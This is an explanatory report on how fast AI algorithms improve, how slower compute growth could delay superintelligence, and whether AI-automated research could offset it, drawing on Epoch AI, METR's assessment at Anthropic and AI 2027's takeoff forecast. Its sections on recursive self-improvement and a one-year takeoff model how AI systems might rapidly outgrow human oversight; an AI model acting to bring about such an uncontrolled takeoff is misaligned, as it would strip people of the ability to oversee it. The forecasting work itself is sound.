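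Byrnes tests the argument on nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes roughly attributes 6x to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning algorithms, 2.5x to optimizations and 8x to better data. Without the hardware gains, the improvement is 100x, or 1.9x a year. If only the learning algorithms count, it is 5x, or 1.3x a year. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows that people who agree on the facts can get very different rates of algorithmic progress if they define it differently.

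*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues at more length that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Beren also suggests that Meta's older Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests for. On this view, newer models look more efficient partly because developers stopped spending compute on things that benchmarks don't measure.

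Gundlach is only partly convinced by the argument for data. Karpathy matched a larger version of GPT-2 with less than a third as much training text, but GPT-2's developers had probably trained on a small collection of text many times. If they had used more text and trained on it once, they might have saved much of that compute even if the text were no better. Gundlach puts the gain from data quality alone at 2x to 4x over the period, and finds the argument more persuasive for specialized benchmarks such as advanced mathematics.

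Byrnes's categories matter less for estimating an arrival date than for judging whether past rates of progress will continue. A company that halves its compute needs with better data gets the same benefit as one that does it with a better optimizer, and the usual definition of algorithmic progress includes both. But optimizations run out, and distillation needs a better teacher. Data gains may depend on rising budgets, and may not carry over to abilities for which nobody has written examples.

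Ho reviews much of the same evidence and arrives at a higher number. After allowing for post-training, Epoch AI's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and finds the implications odd. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10x a year would make its methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 suggests a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a test of general knowledge.

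People inside the leading companies have better data, since they know their own training compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of that year's Claude models came from small training runs, which supports the claim because larger runs can't explain their improvements. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up as AI takes on more of the research, even without much larger runs.

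Kaplan's statement is a good reason to doubt the lowest frontier estimates, at least for the past few years. Ho's 2024 study attributed a minor share of progress to methods, and the 2025 index attributed a little over half. Kaplan's description implies a larger share still. Part of this increase is probably real, since reinforcement learning became important only after the 2024 study's data ended. But "dominated" doesn't give a yearly factor or separate new algorithms from better data, and it describes one company that may be unusually efficient.

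### Which estimate to use

For the arrival formula, about 6x is a reasonable central value, because it describes the best models and includes some of the effect of post-training. It would shorten the base example from 5.6 years to 4.3. The older 3x is still well within the uncertainty, and a forecast that works only with one of the two is too fragile to rely on. Other questions call for other estimates:

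| Question | Estimate per year | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How fast did pretraining improve from 2012 to 2023? | About 3x (Epoch AI's regression) | Some of the gain came from larger training runs |
| How much do better methods help the best models? | About 6x, range 1x to 50x (Ho and colleagues) | Depends heavily on twelve Llama models |
| What is the total rate, with all of post-training included? | About 10x, range 2x to 50x (Epoch AI's review) | An informed guess |
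| How soon will others be able to afford today's level? | 16x to 25x, possibly higher (MIRI's data) | Includes distillation, so it can't predict new capabilities |
| How fast do methods improve for a small model with fixed data? | About 1.6x (Gundlach) | Misses innovations that help only at large scale |
| How much comes from the core learning algorithm alone? | About 1.3x since 2018, after the Transformer (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) | Leaves out data, which also lowers the compute needed |

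## Estimating the delay from slower compute growth

If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, superintelligence in the base example would arrive in 7.7 years instead of 5.6. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need chips for their experiments, and the size of the delay depends largely on how much it slows.

### Why ideas need chips

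Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies.

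More staff would not remove this need. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought's set of interviews with AI researchers, reports that the time needed to run experiments still limits progress when skilled labor is abundant. But skilled people can get more from a small supply of chips by designing experiments better, stopping unpromising ones early, catching bugs before a run starts, or working on problems that need no large experiments.

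Running every test at a small scale saves compute but can make a good idea look unhelpful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which already had enough memory, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew, and developers used it in large models such as Google's PaLM.

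### Labor and compute in one formula

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. A standard version for AI is:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × (research effort)^*λ*

*A* is the efficiency that algorithms have reached so far. *β* measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and *λ* is below 1 if people and experiments working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. When *β* is above zero, the growth rate falls if research effort stays constant, because each year's gains make the next year's harder. To keep algorithms improving 3x a year, companies have to keep increasing their research effort. Slower compute growth can therefore slow algorithmic progress even while the number of chips is still rising.

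Research effort combines labor with experiment compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other:

research effort = (*γ* × compute^*ρ* + (1−*γ*) × labor^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ*−1)/*σ*

The table gives compute and labor equal weight (*γ* = ½) and shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level:

| *σ* | 10 times the labor, same compute | Unlimited labor, same compute | Same labor, half the compute |
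|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | No limit | 0.73x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit | 0.71x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 0.67x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 0.5x |

In the top row, a company that is short of chips can compensate by hiring more people. In the bottom row, the scarcer input sets the limit, and adding more of the other has no effect. The first three rows differ little if compute falls by half, but they differ enormously once labor far outgrows compute. *σ* therefore matters most in a long slowdown or when AI supplies a lot of new labor.

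In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. The companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, as we would expect if compute can easily replace labor, and the resulting estimate of *σ* was 2.58.

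Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different input. An informative experiment may need to be nearly as large as the latest models, so they used the number of such experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

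So the same 27 observations put research in either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on whether the regression includes training compute. Neither estimate is very trustworthy. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Still, if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

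The delay depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a company's research compute grows 4x a year while its training runs grow 5x, it can run a fifth fewer near-frontier experiments each year. If its research compute grows only 2x a year but it stops enlarging its training runs, the number it can run doubles each year. Companies like Anthropic, which released leading models in 2026 without very large training runs, may therefore suffer less from slower compute growth than the second estimate suggests.

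### When compute is the only input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, takes a simpler approach. It assumes that experiment compute is the only research input that matters, and derives the effect on time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
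2. Algorithms improve according to the production function above, with experiment compute as the whole of research effort.
3. Algorithmic progress then settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute. If it ran faster than this, new ideas would get harder to find more quickly than effort grew, and progress would slow down again. At recent growth rates, settling takes a matter of months.
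4. Training and experiments each take a fixed share of research and development compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total.

Together these give:

growth of time horizon = *s* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research and development compute

Here *s* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The paper infers that *s* is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The rates are logarithmic, so a fall from 4x to 2x a year halves the growth rate.

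The paper uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to test whether *s* is constant. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If *s* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on log scales, should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for inefficient balances of model size and data in some models. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

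The lines do flatten a little at the top. More importantly, the test covers only how training compute affects a model's abilities. It doesn't test whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiment compute grows more slowly, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The proportional result relies on an assumption about this.

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. The paper's appendix gives labor two thirds of the weight in research effort and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because compute grows much faster than staff, and partly because compute also contributes directly through larger training runs. If companies also slow their hiring, as they might when money runs short, the cut is again the full 50%.

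### The projected delays

To turn this into dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and training each year from 2018 to 2025. They started with its spending, which they took from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into FLOPs, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently it used them. Both OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew roughly exponentially.

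For later years, they used OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that chips would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before. Under this projection, compute growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. The delay is two years for week-long tasks at the same success rate, and seven years for month-long tasks at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI companies make less of the progress they require before the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer. Week-long tasks, for example, would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

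The paper calls this scenario primarily illustrative, and it is already out of date. OpenAI's forecast predates the increases in AI spending during 2026, and time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the trend the paper extended. The proportional rule and the pattern of longer delays for harder milestones are more useful than the projected dates.

The model also rules out a takeoff driven purely by software, but only by assumption. Labor doesn't appear in its main formula, so even a huge number of highly capable AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. The paper acknowledges this and says that its forecasts hold only until such a takeoff begins, if one does. The estimated delays are therefore not evidence against such a takeoff.

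### The base example with the rates linked

Algorithmic progress probably depends on compute growth partly, which falls between the independent and proportional cases. One way to include this in the arrival formula is to let *d* be the share of algorithmic progress that comes from growth in compute:

new algorithmic growth = old algorithmic growth × (1 − *d* + *d* × new compute growth ÷ old compute growth)

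All growth rates are again logarithmic. If *d* is one half and compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, compute's growth rate halves and algorithmic growth falls to three quarters of its old rate. In the base example, algorithmic growth falls from 0.477 to 0.358 orders of magnitude a year, or from 3x to 2.3x. Compute adds another 0.301, for a total of 0.659, so covering six orders of magnitude takes 6 ÷ 0.659 = 9.1 years.

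| Compute growth after the slowdown | No dependence (*d* = 0) | Half (*d* = 0.5) | Full (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (no slowdown) | 5.6 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 3x | 6.3 years | 6.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 2x | 7.7 years | 9.1 years | 11.1 years |
| 1.5x | 9.2 years | 12.4 years | 19.0 years |
| 1x (no growth) | 12.6 years | 25.1 years | Never |

The degree of dependence, *d*, matters little in a mild slowdown. At 3x, the three cases are less than nine months apart, and uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more. If compute growth stops, superintelligence could be a decade away, a generation away, or unreachable with these methods, depending on *d*.

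Algorithmic progress of 6x a year shortens all of these times. With compute growing 2x a year, arrival would take 5.6 years with no dependence, 6.8 with half dependence and 8.7 with full dependence, compared with 4.3 years without a slowdown.

The table assumes that the slowdown begins immediately. If compute instead grows 4x a year for three more years, AI companies will already have covered more than half of the six orders of magnitude. If growth then drops to 2x a year, arrival takes 6.6, 7.2 or 8.1 years in total. Even with full dependence, the slowdown therefore delays arrival by only two and a half years.

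The production function also suggests values for *d*. If *σ* is 1, compute's contribution to research effort is its weight multiplied by its growth rate, and the same goes for labor. The two weights add up to 1. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used two thirds for labor. But a company that spends its money well should divide it according to what each input contributes, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training a model. Estimates of staff growth also differ, from the 1.6x a year above to about 3x. With experiment compute growing 4x before the slowdown, these figures give:

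| Weight of labor in research | Staff grows 1.6x a year | Staff grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | *d* = 60%, arrival in 9.4 years | *d* = 39%, arrival in 8.7 years |
| One third | *d* = 86%, arrival in 10.4 years | *d* = 72%, arrival in 9.9 years |

All four estimates are longer than the 7.7 years from treating the rates as independent. For a moderate slowdown, nine or ten years seems a better estimate. The calculation is less reliable for a severe slowdown because, if *σ* is below 1, the compute shortage would slow progress more each year.

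### What the AI Futures Model does with experiment compute

The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is more detailed than these formulas. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that the forecaster thinks corresponds to full automation, adjusting for slower compute growth and for AI's own help with research. In the second stage, AI becomes as good as the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of easy gains.

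The same loop operates in every stage. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which improves algorithms with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, and the resulting AI is better at coding and has better research taste. In the model's median settings, *σ* between coding labor and experiment compute is slightly below 1, and unlimited coding labor would raise research effort at most about 15-fold, so a company that has automated all of its coding can still be limited by its supply of chips.

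Eli Lifland's version of the model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 forecast behind AI 2027. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years. Counting experiment compute as an input, which the earlier model did not do, accounts for another. The other three come from new estimates of the time-horizon trend and a lower estimate of how much AI assistance helps before coding is fully automated.

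Two years out of five is a smaller effect than full dependence would suggest, but the model's inputs still imply a fairly high *d*. Its developers assume, partly from surveys of AI researchers, that ten times the experiment compute would produce about 2.5 times the research effort. Since experiment compute is also growing faster than staff, it provides roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. In the base example, a *d* of 70% gives arrival in 9.8 years.

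The timing of the slowdown matters even more in this model than in the base example. In one run with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, full automation of coding arrives in 2030. If growth in training and experiment compute stops at the start of 2027, full automation arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031. The later stop causes a short delay because little progress is still needed by 2029 and researchers keep all the chips they already have. Algorithmic progress also slows gradually, as researchers miss out on experiments they would have run with more chips.

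### Progress that outran compute

The best evidence for a weaker dependence on compute comes from 2024 and 2025. Before then, METR's time horizons grew about 3.3x a year, close to the growth in compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, points out that they grew about 10x a year in those two years. Yet compute grew no faster than before. Under the proportional rule, that speedup would have required compute growth to double on a log scale, from perhaps 3.5x to 12x a year. Epoch AI's capability index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speedup isn't limited to METR's tasks.

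The likely cause is reinforcement learning. Companies had been using very little compute for it, so they could increase that amount many times over by moving chips from other work. After two years at the faster rate, models' time horizons were about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend, equal to about two years of extra progress. This is a real gain from a better method, and companies keep it even if growth returns to its old rate.

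But it is weaker evidence about a long slowdown. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, companies can increase it only as fast as they add chips. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that it would reach that share in 2026 or 2027. One reader noted that the time horizon at 80% success had already returned to roughly its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. So the extra progress may have been a one-time gain, and the next such discovery could come soon or take many years.

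Most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from small training runs, but its total compute was growing very quickly at the time, and its researchers could have used that compute to find the methods that made the small runs work. Outsiders can't tell how many experiments went into each model, so the small runs don't clearly add to the evidence that progress no longer needs compute.

### Improvements that need scale

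Josephson argues that algorithmic progress depends more strongly on compute. With colleagues at the University of Chicago, he reviewed the main changes in language models since 2017 and tested several on a small model with about 165 million parameters. They called a change compute-independent if it helped at small scale, and compute-dependent if it helped little, or did harm, until the model was large. Three compute-independent changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The largest compute-dependent changes, above all the Transformer, can reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent changes.

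The 99% figure is rough. The experiments used only one model size, so the classification is based mostly on the literature. They also left out post-training, where much of the progress since 2024 took place. Gundlach and colleagues got a similar result from separate experiments. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a log scale, to the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, but that estimate relies on the same long extrapolation as their other figures for large models.

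Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. If they couldn't, algorithmic progress should have slowed as full-size runs became rarer, and it didn't. Josephson replies that even "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers can get. Both points seem right, and they suggest that researchers need a lot of compute but don't need to test every idea at full size.

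DeepSeek-V3 fits this view. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. So a company with limited compute can make large algorithmic gains. But according to Josephson, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

Algorithmic progress would depend on compute even if researchers needed none to find ideas, because scale-dependent methods save more compute in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further adds nothing until *T* grows. A company whose training runs stopped growing could face a similar limit, though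 surely a less strict one.

### A build-out that sets the pace

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest version of the case for dependence. RSI (recursive self-improvement) here means AI that can build its own successors. The essay predicts such AI between 2028 and 2032 but argues that it may not quickly lead to superintelligence, because it will learn slowly even though it reasons quickly. Today's models acquire deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months and a great deal of compute. Replacing the human researchers doesn't shorten the training, so the supply of compute would limit the pace of progress until someone invents a much better way for AI to learn.

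That supply would grow more slowly just as these systems arrive. The essay expects yearly chip production to stop rising so quickly after about 2028, partly because chipmakers can't get enough extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. From about 2032, retired chips would begin to offset a large part of the new ones. Growth would resume in earnest only after AI transforms industry:

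- AI makes robots useful for most physical work between 2030 and 2034.
- Manufacturers spend three to five years converting their factories. By 2034 to 2039, robots can support as much chip production as human industry could.
- If robot industry then doubles every year, it can supply 1,000 times as much compute by 2044 to 2050.

With 1,000 times the compute, training cycles become so short that AI can do centuries' worth of research in months. The essay therefore treats about 2050 as an upper bound on when superintelligence becomes feasible, barring a ban or other disruption.

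The author gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before the main slowdown, because someone could invent a better learning method at any time. The twenty-year wait suggested by the title is for the case where nobody does. Someone who already thinks superintelligence is close could accept the whole argument and only add a longer tail to their forecast.

One reader doubted that compute growth would slow so much, since chipmakers can see the shortage coming and order more factory space, and other suppliers can step in if Nvidia's fall short. The author answered that more factories won't help without more lithography machines, and that new generations of chips no longer make each transistor much more efficient. Another reader expected investors to start mass-producing robots before AI makes them profitable, as they did with data centers, which would bring the later dates forward.

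The robot industry's doubling time looks like the weakest part of the argument. No factory system at that scale has doubled every year for ten years. If each doubling took two years, the thousandfold increase would take twenty years and the upper bound would move to about 2060. The first part of the argument is more useful here. If new skills come mainly from training new models, *d* stays high even after AI takes over the research, and it falls only when someone finds a method that learns with much less compute.

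### How to find out

Past data can't settle the value of *d*, because compute and staff grew together at every leading company. To settle it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company randomly give some research teams more people and others more experiment compute, then compare how much each team improves its algorithms. This would be expensive, but the company could save money by giving teams extra AI labor instead of extra staff.

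A survey would be cheaper still. Research managers would estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answers 1.1x, 1.2x and 1.9x. The first two gains multiply to only about 1.3x, so each input limits the gain from the other and *σ* is well below 1. An answer of 1.3x for doubling both would suggest a *σ* near 1 if the team gets diminishing returns from growing as a whole. Managers may guess badly, since few have seen their compute double while their team stayed the same size.

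Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, which would narrow the range of weights in the table above. Measurements of each new method's efficiency gain at several scales would also help. If the gain is much larger in large runs, slower growth in training compute will reduce measured algorithmic progress even at a company with plenty of chips for experiments.

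An actual slowdown in one company's compute growth would also be informative if its competitors' compute kept growing. The useful measure would be how much the company's own researchers improved its algorithms over the following year or two, because it could keep pace for a while by copying methods that its competitors had used their compute to find.

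## Testing whether AI-assisted research can offset slower compute growth

If AI takes over more of the research, algorithms could start improving faster just as compute growth slows, and the projected delays might never happen. In the base example, a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year removes 0.301 orders of magnitude of progress a year. To make up for it, algorithms would have to improve 6x a year instead of 3x. That is 0.778 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.477, or about 1.6 times as fast on a log scale.

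AI has to do more than this if algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, because it must also make up for the experiments that researchers can no longer run:

| Share of algorithmic progress that comes from compute growth | Speedup needed if algorithms were improving 3x a year | Speedup needed if they were improving 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| Half | 2.2x | 1.8x |
| All | 3.3x | 2.8x |

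AI could deliver a speedup of this size without setting off a runaway acceleration, which requires a much stronger effect.

### When progress feeds on itself

AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which can speed up research again. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but in a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some writers use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that needs no human help. They avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

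The loop sustains itself if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles software efficiency, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, doubling software efficiency doubles the research AI can do per month. But each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so progress speeds up only if the research required grows by less than a factor of two each time.

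In a strong loop, each doubling of research input might yield 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59 times as much research as the one before. With twice the research labor, AI finishes it in 79% of the time. In a weak loop that yields only 0.75 doublings, the next one takes 2.52 times as much research and 126% of the time. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the runs look like this:

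| Doubling of software efficiency | Strong loop | Weak loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 3rd | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| 4th | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 5th | 2.4 months | 15.1 months |
| Total | 20 months | 50 months |

The weak loop makes software 32 times as efficient in about four years, so a loop that fails the test can still have a large effect. The strong loop would reach infinite efficiency after 29 months, which is impossible, so some limit must stop it before then.

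Both runs leave out the compute needed for experiments. Suppose labor and experiment compute count equally in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling AI labor then multiplies research effort by only 1.41. The strong loop needs a factor of 1.59 to keep its pace, so each doubling of efficiency takes 12% longer than the last. Without new chips, the loop could sustain itself only if each doubling of research input yielded at least two doublings of efficiency.

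New chips help, but the pace of software progress still depends on how fast experiment compute grows. If experiment compute doubles every year, software growth in the strong loop settles at 8x a year. If experiment compute grows only 1.41x a year, software growth settles at 2.8x a year. Fully automated research can therefore multiply the effect of compute growth and still depend on it. This dependence is weaker if AI labor can easily replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates differ on whether it can.

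### AI 2027's one-year takeoff

AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes a feedback loop strong enough to go from superhuman coder to superintelligence in one year with no growth in training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each stage would take human researchers without AI, then divide by how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress at that stage. They assume a speedup of about 5x for a superhuman coder and 25x for a superhuman AI researcher. A stage that would take human researchers four years without AI would take almost ten months at a constant 5x speedup, or about five months if the speedup rose smoothly from 5x to 25x during the stage.

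These speedups are guesses about systems that didn't exist when Kokotajlo and Lifland made the forecast. The forecast also doesn't show that AI could reach superintelligence without any more compute. In the accompanying Compute Forecast, the leading company's fleet of chips keeps growing, and the company devotes a much larger share of it to experiments. A company could therefore keep its training runs the same size and still give its AI researchers far more chips. If the whole fleet grew more slowly, the one-year estimate would be much harder to defend.

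### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

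Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of information for an outside organization. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

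The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

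The estimate depends on data that outsiders can't see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR included these models and got a higher figure than the 1.7x Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

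Bot Mutiny also reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x, which is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry. Anthropic's figure may differ because its earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

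METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This fits Kaplan's later disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 came from fairly small training runs. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain.

Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new method could have produced the acceleration without any help from AI.

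METR lists several ways it could be wrong. It may have given too little weight to human causes, and AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, where models may be improving faster than on other tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

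The redactions are the largest problem for outsiders who want to judge the result. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

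METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence they saw, but most of those on the project came to believe in an acceleration that METR considers surprising, since diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make one hard to achieve. That makes the roughly twofold estimate more credible. The 80% figure is much weaker, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning and METR calls it a guess.

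The acceleration probably began before Anthropic acknowledged it. METR found that the company's public risk report from August understated how fast progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

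### Why 1.9x does not go into the formula

METR's 1.9x is larger than the 1.6x that the base example requires, but the two numbers measure different things. The 1.6x applies to algorithms alone, while AECI rises with anything that makes models better, including larger training runs.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why algorithmic progress must have accelerated by more than 1.9x. In the base example, effective compute grows by 1.079 orders of magnitude a year. At 1.9 times that rate, it grows by 2.05. Training compute still provides 0.602 of this, so algorithms must provide the remaining 1.45, three times their old rate. Cotra similarly estimates 2.5x to 3x. Even METR's low value of 1.3x would imply that algorithms are improving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

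This calculation relies on Anthropic's training compute having grown as quickly as in the base example. If the company's training runs grew more slowly, algorithms already accounted for more of its progress and would have needed a smaller speedup. If training runs did not grow at all, the speedup would be 1.9x. Since Anthropic released small models that advanced the frontier, a speedup between 1.9x and 3x seems more likely than the full 3x.

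That still looks like enough to cancel the slowdown, but there are good reasons not to put it into the formula. METR attributes about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI. The measurement also covers only one year at one company, while in the base example the faster rate must last more than five years. Cotra points out that, as ideas get harder to find, AI would have to speed up researchers by an ever larger factor just to keep progress at its new rate.

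The most serious problem is that METR measured the speedup while Anthropic's supply of compute was growing very quickly. Researchers with faster AI assistants could get more chips to test their ideas. If compute growth slowed, they would have fewer chips than they expected, so the same assistants would probably help less.

### What productivity reports add

Anthropic's employees report much larger speedups. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

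People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In spring 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers work on 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% more productive. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains.

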